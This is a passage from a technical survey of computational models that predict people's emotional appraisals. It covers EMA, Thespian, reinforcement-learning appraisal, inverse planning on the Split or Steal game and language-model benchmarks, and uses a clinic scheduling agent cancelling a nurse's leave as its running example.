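Gratch and Marsella's version of EMA can appraise an event from another person's point of view, but it allows people to differ only in what they want. It couldn't represent the fact that Dana didn't know the clinic had asked for volunteers. Thespian, a system for interactive stories, can represent such differences in knowledge. In *Modeling Appraisal in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Si, Marsella and Pynadath give each character a model of every other character's weighted goals, beliefs and way of making decisions. A character can hold several competing models of another character at once. For example, Red Riding Hood might think it 40% likely that the wolf wants to eat people, and revise that figure as she watches what the wolf does.

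Before acting, a character in Thespian simulates how the others would respond, how it would respond to them, and so on for a fixed number of steps. Thespian calculates appraisals from the utilities in these simulations. Goal congruence is the change in a character's utility divided by their utility beforehand, so a meal that adds 10 to utility matters ten times as much to a wolf that started with a utility of 1 as to a wolf that started with 10. Dividing by a utility close to zero can produce absurdly large values. This is presumably why, in one demonstration, being greeted has a relevance of 3 × 10¹⁰ for the listener, while getting an answer to a question has a relevance of 0.49 for the person who asked.

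Control is the probability that something will get the person out of trouble. After the wolf swallows Granny, only the hunter can save her. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he is nearby and a 60% chance that his shot would kill the wolf, her control is 50% × 60% = 30%. The hunter may estimate these chances differently, so he could misjudge how frightened she is. Likewise, the clinic's agent may know that a colleague would swap with Dana, but until Dana knows this, she will feel she has little control.

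Thespian also has a procedure for assigning blame. It starts with whoever directly caused the harm and checks whether someone coerced them. A person counts as coerced if every other option would have left them worse off than before, but the option they chose did not. If so, the procedure looks for an earlier action that put them in that position and assigns the blame to whoever took it. Si and colleagues test this on a story in which a commander orders reluctant marksmen to shoot a prisoner. The marksmen would suffer for disobeying, so the prisoner holds the commander fully responsible, which matches people's judgements in an earlier study.

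The definition gives odd results at the clinic. Suppose Dana's manager would get into trouble for anything except cancelling her leave. If he doesn't mind hurting her, cancelling is the only option that doesn't leave him worse off, so Thespian classifies him as coerced. If he does mind, every option leaves him worse off, so Thespian classifies him as not coerced and fully responsible. Dana would probably hold the first manager responsible and consider the second coerced.

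### Scherer's checks as reinforcement learning

Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, derive appraisals from the numbers that a program uses to learn. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. For each action *a* in situation *s*, it keeps an estimate *q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward. After reaching a new situation *s*′ and receiving a reward *R*, it adjusts the estimate by

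Δ = α[*R* + γ max *q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the new situation. Δ is positive when the outcome is better than the program predicted and negative when it is worse.

Zhang and colleagues use these quantities for four of the 14 checks in Scherer's theory:

| Check | Calculation |
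|---|---|
| Suddenness | 1 minus how often this action has led to this new situation |
| Goal relevance | The size of Δ, whether positive or negative |
| Conduciveness | 0.5 + 0.5Δ, with Δ limited to between −1 and 1, so that 0.5 is neutral |
| Power | The average *q* of the actions now available, minus the lowest |

Power is zero when there is only one option or when all options are equally good. A classifier then converts the four values into emotions. Zhang and colleagues trained it on data simulated from Scherer's published table of appraisal patterns.

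To test the model, they wrote 11 short stories about people using technology, each designed to evoke one emotion. In the fear story, a student's internet connection fails during an online exam and he doesn't know how to fix it. Participants either rated how strongly the character would feel each emotion or matched each story to a single emotion. In the table, *R*² is the share of variation in people's answers that the model accounted for, and the error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

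| Stories and task | Participants | *R*² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven varied emotions, rated | 42 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Seven varied emotions, one per story | 30 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, rated | 34 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, one per story | 34 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The 0.92 is less impressive than it looks because Zhang and colleagues wrote the stories to fit the theory's patterns, built a separate model of each story by hand, and tuned the classifier to match the participants' precision. The participants were judging fictional characters, so the results show agreement with observers' ideas about emotion, not with anyone's own feelings. The *R*² for rated negative emotions is low partly because the ratings were so similar that there was little variation to explain.

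The model has no check for blame, which is a serious gap for predicting resentment. In the rage story, an exam system crashes, and the student has reported the same fault to his school several times. Participants could blame the school for ignoring him. The model predicts rage whoever is to blame, because the crash is sudden, matters to the student, blocks his goal and leaves him some power.

The model's predictions also depend on what people have learned to expect. If the clinic repeatedly cancels Dana's leave, she comes to expect less value from booking a day off. The next cancellation then produces a Δ close to zero, which the model treats as almost neutral. That may describe her feelings well, but it misses the loss to her welfare, which a count of her complaints would also miss.

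### Dana's case as a calculation

The calculation below uses invented numbers and simpler formulas than any of these programs use. Going to the wedding has a utility of 5 for Dana, and the cancellation cuts her chance of going from 0.9 to 0.1. The agent estimates how accountable she will hold the clinic at 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its confidence that going to the wedding is one of her goals is 0.9.

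| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) | 4 |
| Anger | 0.75 × 4 | 3 |
| Negative emotion if she has the goal | 4 + 3 | 7 |
| Expected negative emotion | 0.9 × 7 | 6.3 |

The distress formula multiplies utility by the change in probability, as GAMYGDALA does. EMA multiplies utility by the probability itself, which would give 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. Gratch, Marsella, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, point out that the two approaches can make opposite predictions as a situation unfolds. Suppose the clinic first warns Dana that her leave is in doubt, which lowers her chance of going to 0.5, and later confirms the cancellation, which lowers it to 0.1. The change formula gives a distress of 2 each time, while EMA's formula gives 2.5 and then 4.5. An agent that used the change formula and considered only peak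 distress would deliver bad news in stages, because each stage would score lower than a single announcement.

Neither program scales anger by the degree of blame, so the accountability factor of 0.75 is an addition. It makes the forecast depend on how the clinic behaves. If asking for volunteers first reduced accountability to 0.25, anger would fall to 1 and expected negative emotion to 4.5. Dana's distress would still be 4, and she would still miss the wedding. The total of 7 also counts the missed wedding twice, once as distress and again as the basis for anger, so it would be a poor measure of welfare loss.

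The last step assumes that Dana will feel nothing if the agent is wrong about the wedding, but she might still mind losing a day off, which would make 6.3 slightly too low.

### The missing list of goals

The result depends heavily on the utility of 5. A utility of 1, for the colleague who was only using up her allowance, would reduce the result from 6.3 to 1.26. The leave record contains neither utility.

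In all these programs, a person entered the goals by hand. Dr Tom's utilities are constants that Gratch and Marsella chose. In Zhang and colleagues' models, reaching the goal usually earns 10 points and failing loses 10. This works for a fictional character, which has exactly the goals its designer gives it, but a list of a real person's goals is never complete. To model 2.6 seconds of film, Marsella and Gratch specified eight facts about the world and seven possible actions, and they still describe the result as their best guess at what was in the actor's mind.

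A goal that is missing from the list adds nothing to the predicted distress, and the program gives no warning. The agent's 0.9 confidence applies only to the goal it has considered. Suppose the agent avoids disrupting Dana's wedding by cancelling another nurse's day off, without knowing what that nurse had planned. The predicted distress is zero, but the nurse may have waited months for a hospital appointment that day. An agent that always chose the option with the lowest predicted distress would tend to burden the people who had told it least about their plans.

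One remedy is for the agent to assume that any approved day off matters a fair amount until it learns otherwise. It could also try to infer staff's goals from their past choices, or ask them what their leave is for, though some will have good reasons not to say. Even with a complete list of someone's goals, the agent would need to know how much each one matters to them. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether Dana would think the extra pay made up for missing the wedding.

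## Inferring what a person wants before predicting how they will feel

Programs such as EMA need someone to enter a person's goals by hand. Inverse planning infers those goals from the person's choices, by finding which wants and beliefs would have produced those choices. As *AutoToM* (2025) explains, the method assumes that people act rationally, given what they want and believe.

Suppose the clinic offers double pay to anyone who will work on the day of the wedding, and Dana declines. Before the offer, the agent put the chance that the day was special to her at 20%. It estimates that a nurse would decline 90% of the time if the day was special and 30% of the time if it was an ordinary day off. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

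(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

Her refusal raises the chance from 20% to 43%. If the colleague who is only using up her allowance accepts the offer, the same rule lowers the chance for her from 20% to about 3%. The agent can begin to tell the two nurses apart without asking about their plans.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) extended inverse planning to emotions. Its model has three modules. The first infers what a person wants and believes, the second computes how that person would appraise an event, and the third converts the appraisals into predicted emotions.

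### From a lottery to a game show

The model builds on earlier work by Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), who studied how observers predict the feelings of people playing a lottery. Their model used three numbers: the amount won, the prediction error (the amount won minus the amount the player expected), and the size of that error regardless of sign. For a player who won $60, the numbers are 60, 20 and 20 if they expected $40, and 60, −20 and 20 if they expected $80. These three numbers were enough to match observers' predictions of eight emotions well.

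Lottery players make no decisions and don't interact, so the model predicts the same emotions for everyone who gets the same result. Houlihan and colleagues therefore chose a situation in which people reveal something about themselves before the outcome, the "Split or Steal" round of the British game show *Golden Balls*.

Two players, here Arthur and Bella, promise each other in front of a studio audience that they will split a pot of money. Each then secretly chooses to split or steal, and they reveal their choices together. With a pot of $100,000, the payoffs are:

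| | Bella splits | Bella steals |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur splits | $50,000 each | Arthur gets nothing, Bella gets $100,000 |
| Arthur steals | Arthur gets $100,000, Bella gets nothing | Nothing for either |

Whatever Bella does, Arthur never earns less by stealing. Yet real contestants split about half the time, so they must want something besides money.

### Inferring a player's wants

The model gives each of six possible wants a weight between 0 and 1. Three of the wants concern the outcome itself, and the other three concern what the outcome makes people think of the player.

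| Concern | Weight on the outcome | Weight on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Money | *w*₁: winning as much as possible | *v*₁: not seeming greedy |
| Advantageous inequity | *w*₂: not getting more than the other player | *v*₂: seeming unwilling to take advantage |
| Disadvantageous inequity | *w*₃: not getting less than the other player | *v*₃: seeming hard to take advantage of |

Leaving reputation aside, the expected utility of Arthur's choice *a* is

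EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b*) × {*w*₁ν(*M* − *r*) − *w*₂ν(*A*) − *w*₃ν(*D*)}

The sum runs over Bella's two possible choices *b*, and *p*(*b*) is how likely Arthur thinks each one is. *M* is the money he wins, and *r* (around $1,000 in the model) is what he expected to win before he learned the size of the pot. *A* is how much more he gets than Bella, and *D* is how much less. The function ν(*x*) is log(1 + |*x*|) with the sign of *x*, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

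Reputation adds three terms:

EU′(*a*) = EU(*a*) − *v*₁ν(ŵ₁ × pot) + *v*₂ν(ŵ₂ × pot) + *v*₃ν(ŵ₃ × pot)

Here ŵ₁, ŵ₂ and ŵ₃ are the weights that Arthur expects a rational onlooker to infer from his choice. The model calculates them with a nested step of inverse planning, in which the simulated Arthur imagines the audience working out what he wants.

People don't always pick the option with the highest utility, so the model uses a softmax rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

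P(*a* | *w*, *v*, *p*) ∝ exp(λ × EU′(*a*))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A higher λ makes choices more consistent, and Houlihan and colleagues set it at 2. Bayes's rule then turns the prediction around, from a choice to the wants and beliefs behind it:

P(*w*, *v*, *p* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *w*, *v*, *p*) × P(*w*, *v*, *p*)

The last term is the prior, meaning how common each combination of wants and beliefs is before anyone has seen the choice.

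Suppose, with invented weights and no reputation terms, that Arthur is 80% sure Bella will split the $100,000, and that *w*₁ and *w*₃ are both 0.5. An observer thinks it equally likely that taking more than his share bothers Arthur a lot (*w*₂ = 0.5) or hardly at all (*w*₂ = 0.1).

| | Minds a good deal | Hardly minds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of splitting | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Expected utility of stealing | −0.69 | 2.99 |
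| Probability that he splits | 99.8% | 26% |

If Arthur splits, the observer's estimate of the chance that he minds a lot rises from 50% to 79%. One choice is evidence about his values, but not enough to be sure of them.

Houlihan and colleagues compared the full model's inferences with those of people who had seen a player's choice. When a player split, both the model and the people inferred that the player cared less about money, cared more about not taking advantage of the other player, and expected the other player to split too. The model's prior came from observers' own ratings of players, averaged over both choices, so the comparison mainly tests whether the model changes its estimates in the right direction after seeing a choice.

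### From wants to appraisals

Once both players have revealed their choices, the model uses the inferred wants and beliefs to compute four kinds of appraisal. The table shows these appraisals for one concern, doing worse than Bella, for the version of Arthur who minds inequity a lot. In this example, he chose to split and she chose to steal.

| Appraisal | What the model computes | Arthur's value |
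|---|---|---|
| Achieved utility | How good or bad the outcome is for him | −10.0 |
| Prediction error | The outcome minus what he expected | −10.0 |
| Counterfactual on Bella's action | How much better he would have done if she had split, multiplied by how likely he thought that was | 9.1 |
| Counterfactual on his own action | How much better he would have done if he had stolen, multiplied by how likely he would have been to steal had he known her choice | 10.0 |

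Before comparing outcomes, the model undoes the logarithm in the utilities. It then raises the size of each result to the power 0.4 so that large pots don't outweigh everything else.

These values depend on how much Arthur trusted Bella. If he had thought she was only 20% likely to split, the counterfactual on her action would have been 5.2 instead of 9.1, because he would have had less reason to imagine the better outcome. A scheduling agent could reason the same way about Dana, who would compare the cancellation with the leave she had good reason to expect.

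The model computes all four appraisals for money and for each kind of inequity. For each reputation concern, it computes only the achieved utility and the counterfactual on Arthur's own action, because his reputation in the model depends only on his choice. A final appraisal measures how unexpected Bella's choice was, bringing the total to 19.

### From appraisals to 20 emotions

Hand-built programs use fixed rules to turn appraisals into emotions, but Houlihan and colleagues had their model learn the rules from people's predictions. They showed 554 American observers a video of two contestants negotiating, then showed each of them eight games with invented outcomes. For each game, the observer saw a photograph of a player, the size of the pot and both players' choices, and rated how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions, from devastation to joy.

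The model calculates each emotion's strength by taking a weighted sum of the 19 appraisals and converting it to a value between 0 and 1. This requires 380 weights, enough to fit many accidental patterns in the ratings. The researchers therefore used a method that pushes a weight to zero unless the ratings provide good evidence for it. The resulting mapping is sparse, so most emotions depend on only some of the appraisals.

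Many of the weights are intuitive. Joy rises with money won, and guilt rises when a player who dislikes taking advantage of others gets the whole pot. The list leaves out hope and fear because the researchers studied only reactions to a known outcome. An agent would need something more to predict how Dana feels while her leave is still uncertain.

### When Arthur splits and Bella steals

Observers expect a player in Arthur's position to feel envy and contempt, among other things. The model predicts envy, fury and contempt from overlapping appraisals, weighted differently for each emotion. The table lists the weights most relevant to betrayal.

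| Appraisal | Sign after the betrayal | Envy | Fury | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming off worse than Bella, compared with what he expected | Negative | −2.9 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| How much less badly he would have come off if she had split | Positive | 4.8 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Money won, compared with what he expected | Negative | 0 | −4.3 | 0 |

A negative weight on a negative appraisal strengthens the emotion, so every nonzero weight in the table adds to what Arthur feels. Envy depends on the unexpected gap between the players and the thought that Bella could have prevented it. Contempt depends mostly on that thought. Fury depends on it even more, and also on losing money that Arthur had expected to win. Fury also rises if he cares about seeming hard to exploit (a weight of 7.3, compared with 3.1 for contempt and none for envy).

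Suppose Arthur had stolen too. He would still leave with nothing, and Bella would still have broken her promise, but he would not have won less than she did. Observers predict that he would feel less envy and contempt and more guilt in this case. The model also predicts less envy, along with more regret. An appraisal based only on Arthur's winnings would be the same in both cases.

Interpreting any one weight alone is risky because the appraisals overlap. For instance, the unexpectedness of Bella's choice has a weight of −2.6 for fury, which alone would mean that a surprising betrayal causes less anger. But the other appraisals already include Arthur's expectations, and this weight probably corrects for that.

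The model also can't account for excuses. Its only input about Bella is her choice, so it would predict the same fury if she had stolen to pay for her child's operation or had picked up the wrong ball by mistake. This matters little in a game where everyone knows the rules and both players have promised to split, but it would be a serious fault at the clinic, as it is in GAMYGDALA.

### How closely the model matches observers

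To test the model, Houlihan and colleagues recruited another 1,512 observers and gave them 20 specific players to judge. Each player had a photograph and a short description, such as "Hospital nurse" or "Stock broker at an investment firm". The model's weights still came only from the first group of observers, who had seen no descriptions.

The researchers measured agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient. For predictions *x* and ratings *y*, it is

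2 cov(*x*, *y*) / {var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean *x* − mean *y*)²}

An ordinary correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The concordance coefficient also falls if the predictions are too high, too low or too spread out. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a model's predictions are always 0.2 too high, the correlation is 1 but the concordance is only 0.67.

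The full model reached 0.854. The researchers then made two versions with parts disabled. One lacked inverse planning, so it ignored what a player's choice revealed and assumed the wants and beliefs of players in general. The other predicted emotions from money alone. The last column of the table shows how well each version predicted how a particular player's emotions would differ from those of a player without a description.

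| Version | Agreement on emotions | Agreement on differences between players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inverse planning | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Without social wants | 0.663 | 0.116 |

Without inverse planning, the model did noticeably worse on envy, relief, gratitude, pride and joy, and could not capture surprise at all. Observers were most likely to predict that a player would be surprised when that player split and the other stole. To explain this, a model has to represent the fact that people who split usually expect the other player to split too.

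Without social wants, the model largely failed to predict envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It also predicted joy poorly, even though joy seems like the emotion most likely to depend on how much money a player wins. Observers predicted about as much joy for a player who split and took half the pot as for one who stole and took all of it.

A clinic should pay most attention to the last column. A model without inverse planning still scores 0.762 on emotions in general, because much of the variation comes from whether a player won or lost. But it can't predict how one player will differ from another. Similarly, an agent could predict the average nurse's reaction to cancelled leave quite well and still predict the same reaction for Dana and her colleague.

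The full model's 0.439 is much better than 0.089 but leaves a lot unexplained, partly because observers disagreed about how the players would differ. The model did best on the players they agreed about. In one case, observers thought a software engineer cared more than a city council member about not being taken advantage of. Both the observers and the model predicted that the engineer would feel more envy if he split and his opponent stole.

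The researchers gave the model a separate group of observers' ratings of what each player wanted and expected, so the model did not infer these from the job descriptions. The test therefore shows that the model can use a good description of someone's wants to predict the emotions that observers would expect, but someone still has to supply the description. The ratings largely reflected stereotypes, as the researchers intended, because the observers knew little more than each player's face and job. An agent that learned from such ratings might assume that a nurse without children minds losing her leave less than a mother does.

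### Observers' predictions and players' feelings

Houlihan and colleagues say that they modeled people's intuitive theory of emotion and did not test whether that theory is accurate. They compared the model's predictions only with observers' predictions. They could not compare them with what players felt in these games, because they had made up the outcomes. A model that matched observers' predictions perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

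*How Expression and Context Determine Second-person Judgments of Emotion* (Hoegen, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how large those mistakes could be. Pairs of participants played ten rounds of a similar game for lottery tickets while watching each other by webcam. If both split, they got five tickets each. If only one stole, that player got ten and the other got none. If both stole, they got one each. Afterwards, the players watched short clips of the moments after each result and rated their own feelings and their partner's at the time, from −50 (negative) to 50 (positive).

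Players' ratings of their partners' feelings correlated only 0.397 with the partners' own ratings, and so explained about 16% of the variation. But the two sets of ratings were very similar when averaged for each type of outcome. Both averages were highest when the two players split, and negative for a player who split while the other stole. People apparently know how a typical player feels after being cheated, but are much worse at judging how a particular player feels on a given occasion.

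Unlike participants in Houlihan and colleagues' study, those in this study rated only how positive or negative a feeling was, and they judged a partner's face as well as the outcome. The faces may have misled them, because some expressions they took as signs of feeling were unrelated to what their partners reported. The correlation therefore can't be used to estimate the model's accuracy, but it is a reason not to treat 0.854 as an estimate of that accuracy either.

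A later paper, *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, uses the same kind of model to predict which actions people will choose when they want to influence someone else's emotions. The predictions closely match people's choices, but this still compares the model with people's ideas about emotion. The work also shows that a model built to predict feelings can easily be used to change them.

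### Inverse planning outside the game

Split or Steal offers only two choices, with exact payoffs. Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that the important features of most real social situations are harder to identify. At work, for example, Dana can book leave, swap shifts, turn down overtime or stay late, and she could have many motives for each.

Like the hand-built programs, the model can't account for a want that its designers left out, and it will attribute the person's choice to some other want. If Arthur split because he had promised his dying father never to cheat, the model would have to explain his choice using its six weights. An agent whose list covered only pay, rest and fairness would infer from Dana's refusal of double pay that she badly needed rest. It might then offer her a different day off, which wouldn't help her.

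When the list includes the right wants, modelling beliefs and reputation as well can prevent serious errors. Suppose one nurse values a day off at 10 but thinks the clinic has only a 10% chance of honouring it, while another values it at 1 and is certain of getting it. Booking the day has an expected value of 1 for both, so both may decide it isn't worth the trouble. An agent that looked only at bookings would conclude that neither cares much about leave. Inverse planning allows for both explanations, that a nurse doesn't much want the day off or that she doubts she will get it, until another choice distinguishes them, such as what each nurse does once the clinic guarantees her leave.

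When the junior nurse volunteers to give up her day off because refusing feels risky, a model without reputation terms would infer that she didn't much want it. A model with those terms would also account for the possibility that she volunteered because her manager was watching, and would give more weight to what she chose when nobody was watching.

Someone has to write a separate model for each of these situations, which is impractical for an agent that encounters new ones every day. *AutoToM* automates this step for questions about what people want and believe. For each question, it proposes which mental states to include, adjusts that choice, and then runs the inverse planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines inverse planning with language models, and warns that systems relying on deep learning alone may pass tests of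 social reasoning by using shortcuts. Both methods infer mental states, so an agent that used them would still need a way to predict Dana's emotions from what she wants.

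## Using a language model to predict appraisals and emotions

A language model could handle situations that nobody has modelled in advance. It is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. It accepts questions in ordinary English, so the clinic's agent could describe Dana's cancelled leave to it and ask how she would feel.

The agent could put the question to the model in three ways. It could ask for emotions directly, with a list to choose from. It could ask for appraisal ratings, such as how far Dana would agree that someone else is responsible. Or it could have the model write a few sentences on how Dana would see the event, then add them to the description before asking for ratings or emotions. The clinic can check ratings and written reasoning against what its staff know. If the model predicts anger because Dana will think nobody looked for a volunteer,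 her manager can point out that she knows someone did.

*Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* (Tak and Gratch, 2023) tested whether two early models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could predict people's appraisals and emotions. The models read people's accounts of emotional memories, and their appraisal ratings and emotion labels agreed significantly with the people's own. They did worse on an imaginary coin-flipping game with varying stakes and scores, where they had trouble predicting how strong people's emotions would be and how people would cope. They also gave the wrong odds of winning for players whose game was already over, which Tak and Gratch tried to fix by adding a reminder.

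### How well models match people's own accounts

The fullest test so far is *CAREBench*, from May 2026. It asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent event that had mattered to them emotionally. Each narrator answered five open questions, on relevance, certainty, goal congruence, control and accountability. They then rated 22 statements about the event from 1 to 5, rated how positive and how negative it had made them feel, and chose from ten groups of positive emotions and ten groups of negative ones. For each of 500 stories, five observers read only the story and answered the same questions the way they thought the narrator would.

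Six models did the observers' task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are large commercial models, and Qwen 3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B are small general ones. The other two are small models with extra training, PsyLLM on counselling dialogues and EmoLLaMA on emotion-analysis tasks. The table gives the error and F1 of three of the models and the observers, taking the narrator's own answers as correct. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the predictions include most of the emotions the narrator chose and few others.

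| Measure | Observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | PsyLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on appraisal ratings | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Error on strength of negative feeling | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 | 0.284 |
| F1 for negative emotions | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.593 |
| F1 for positive emotions | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 | 0.441 |

The commercial models beat the observers on everything except positive emotions, where all six models did worse. They often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration.

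The lead on appraisal ratings is less impressive than it looks. The error is a share of the scale's length, so 0.357 is about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. If narrators had used all five points equally often, a model that answered 3 every time would have had an error of 0.354. Because the measure squares each mistake, it favors answers near the middle of the scale, which may be one reason PsyLLM had the lowest error on appraisals but was behind both commercial models on every other row. The observers' error is also for individuals, and averaging all five observers' ratings would have reduced it, so a manager who asked several of Dana's colleagues might do better than the table suggests.

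The stories also made the models' task easier than the agent's would be. A chatbot helped the narrators write them and asked how the situation had left them feeling, so many stories state the emotion. One narrator, whose flight to Disneyland Paris was cancelled just before take-off, wrote of feeling "very, very angry and heartbroken". A model can pick anger for that story largely by reading the word "angry". The clinic's agent has to make its prediction before Dana has felt anything, so the same models would probably do worse for the clinic.

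### Blame is harder to predict than distress

All six models did worse on accountability, control and certainty than on relevance. The researchers note that children acquire appraisals in a similar order. Children first learn to tell whether something matters to a person and is good or bad for them, and later who is to blame and what the person can do.

This pattern of errors is a problem for an agent that needs to predict resentment. To predict that Dana will be upset, a model mainly has to recognise that the wedding matters to her and that the cancellation stops her going. To predict that she will resent the clinic, it also has to work out whom she will hold responsible and whether she will think they had a choice. The table gives the errors for the statements most relevant to Dana's case.

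| Statement | Observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This situation matters to me | 0.217 | 0.182 | 0.180 |
| This situation relates to my goals and plans | 0.442 | 0.500 | 0.435 |
| Someone else is responsible | 0.402 | 0.393 | 0.451 |
| Someone caused this intentionally | 0.405 | 0.332 | 0.431 |
| This situation is fair and deserved | 0.355 | 0.344 | 0.348 |

GPT-5.2 was worse than the observers at judging other people's responsibility and intention. Claude was better at both, but it made its largest error on the statement about whether the event related to the narrator's goals and plans, which is what distinguishes Dana from the colleague who was using up her allowance.

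The models also missed more anger than the observers did. When narrators said they had felt angry, frustrated or annoyed, the observers recognised this 65% of the time, GPT-5.2 58% and Claude 56%. When Claude predicted anger, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 74% for the observers. An agent therefore has good reason to stop and think when such a model predicts anger, but it can't safely assume that nobody will be angry when the model doesn't. If these rates held at the clinic, an agent that went ahead whenever the model predicted no anger would overlook about two in five angry nurses.

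### Whether writing out the reasoning helps

Language models often do better on mathematics when they write out their steps before answering. The evidence on emotions is mixed.

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 1,280 questions based on 20 background stories. In one story, Amy wants to go to the local state college, believes she can influence the decision, and then learns that the college has rejected her. Some questions asked how she would feel, and others gave her emotion and asked what she had wanted or what had happened. The researchers compared the models' answers with the most common answers from 567 people. The models agreed with these answers about as often as individual participants did, and asking the models to think step by step raised their agreement by 6.9 percentage points.

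In *CAREBench*, adding the narrator's written reasoning (their answers to the five open questions) reduced the error on appraisal ratings for every model, by 0.019 for Claude and 0.052 for Llama. The models' own answers to the same questions raised the error for every model except Llama and lowered the F1 for negative emotions for all six. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 0.630 to 0.527, below the observers' score.

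Exaggeration may be part of the cause. One narrator, who had watched his favourite basketball team lose a big game, was asked whether he had felt in control. He said no, because he was just watching from home. In Claude's version of his answer, he felt "completely powerless and frustrated". A model that treats such a sentence as evidence will predict stronger emotions than the narrator had.

The two results are consistent if the benefit depends on what the model has to work out. Amy's story includes what she wants and how much control she thinks she has, so the model only has to combine the facts correctly. The stories in *CAREBench* leave out much of the narrator's view, so the model has to guess it, and any mistake carries over into the next prediction. Dana's leave record, with its date and approval, is more like the *CAREBench* stories.

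Instructions based on a psychological theory might improve the model's reasoning. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Belay, Ameer and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary step-by-step prompts with two kinds of theory-based prompt in 11 languages. One took the model through an appraisal of the event. The other followed the Schachter–Singer theory, which says an emotion is bodily arousal plus the person's explanation for it. Both generally improved on ordinary prompts. The appraisal prompts did best at judging the severity of depression, and the Schachter–Singer prompts did best at detecting stress, where they raised one model's F1 from 63.1% to 76.5%. In all of these tasks, the model labels the state of someone who has already written about it, so the gains may not carry over to forecasting.

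A person's own account helps most where models are weakest, which is the most useful finding for the clinic. *CAREBench* added the narrator's reasoning on one dimension at a time, in tests on the four smaller models, and found the largest gains from accountability, control and certainty. Before cancelling anything, the agent could ask Dana how she would see it if the clinic needed her that day, and what she would expect it to have tried first. Her answer would improve the prediction and might make it unnecessary, since she could say that she can't come.

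### Emotions that are too tidy

People who feel the same emotion can appraise their situations differently. One nurse may be angry about losing her leave because she thinks it unfair, while another may accept that it was fair but be angry that nobody told her sooner.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tests whether models allow for this variety. Its benchmark, CoRE, has 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each scenario describes an event for the reader to imagine and names the emotion it caused. The reader rates the event from 1 to 11 on 17 appraisal dimensions, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. In the 2026 revision, 72 Americans rated 30 scenarios each, and eight models rated all 270. The models included Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model than the one in *CAREBench*.

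Each scenario's 17 ratings define a point in a 17-dimensional space, and the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how widely each cloud spread and how far apart the clouds were. All eight models produced tighter clouds that were further apart than people's, and the two newest models were among the most extreme. A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from the ratings alone reached an F1 of 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models'.

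Some of the variation in the human ratings is noise, because participants agreed only modestly with one another and each rating is an average over about four of them. But the researchers report that their findings held when they controlled for sampling noise. Removing the emotion's name from the models' questions moved the clouds somewhat closer together, but every model still separated the emotions more sharply than people did, so naming the emotion doesn't explain the result either.

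GPT-4, an older model, had the same tendency. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) used 200 short stories, each written to suggest one of 20 emotions. A classifier given ten appraisal ratings per story identified the intended emotion 94.5% of the time when the ratings came from GPT-4 and 45.8% of the time when they came from people. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4 gave nearly the same answers each time, while the human ratings came from many people. In a second study, on real events, GPT-4's ratings on 20 of 21 appraisals were closer to those of the average reader than to those of the person who had lived through the event.

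A model like this would predict the typical nurse's reaction to losing her leave, and describe it more neatly than any nurse would. Asking several models would not help much. *Too Categorical to be Human* found that different models, even those from different companies, agreed about an emotion more closely than different groups of people did. If five models all predict that Dana will be disappointed but not angry, their predictions may reflect the same stereotype.

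The agent also cannot rely on a model to show when people would disagree. *CAREBench* put the same questions repeatedly to the four smaller models and checked whether their answers varied most on the ratings that had divided the five observers. The rank correlation was between −0.06 and 0.20, where 0 means no relationship. At best, the models' most variable rating was also the observers' most disputed one about 5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for guessing among the 22 ratings. Telling the models an observer's age, background and personality did not reliably help. An agent that took a model's consistent answers as a sign of certainty could therefore be confident in cases where people disagree.

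### Appraisals inside the model

Researchers can also look for appraisals in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its successive layers produce as they process text. If a simple formula can recover a fact about the text from these numbers, the model must have recorded that fact in some form.

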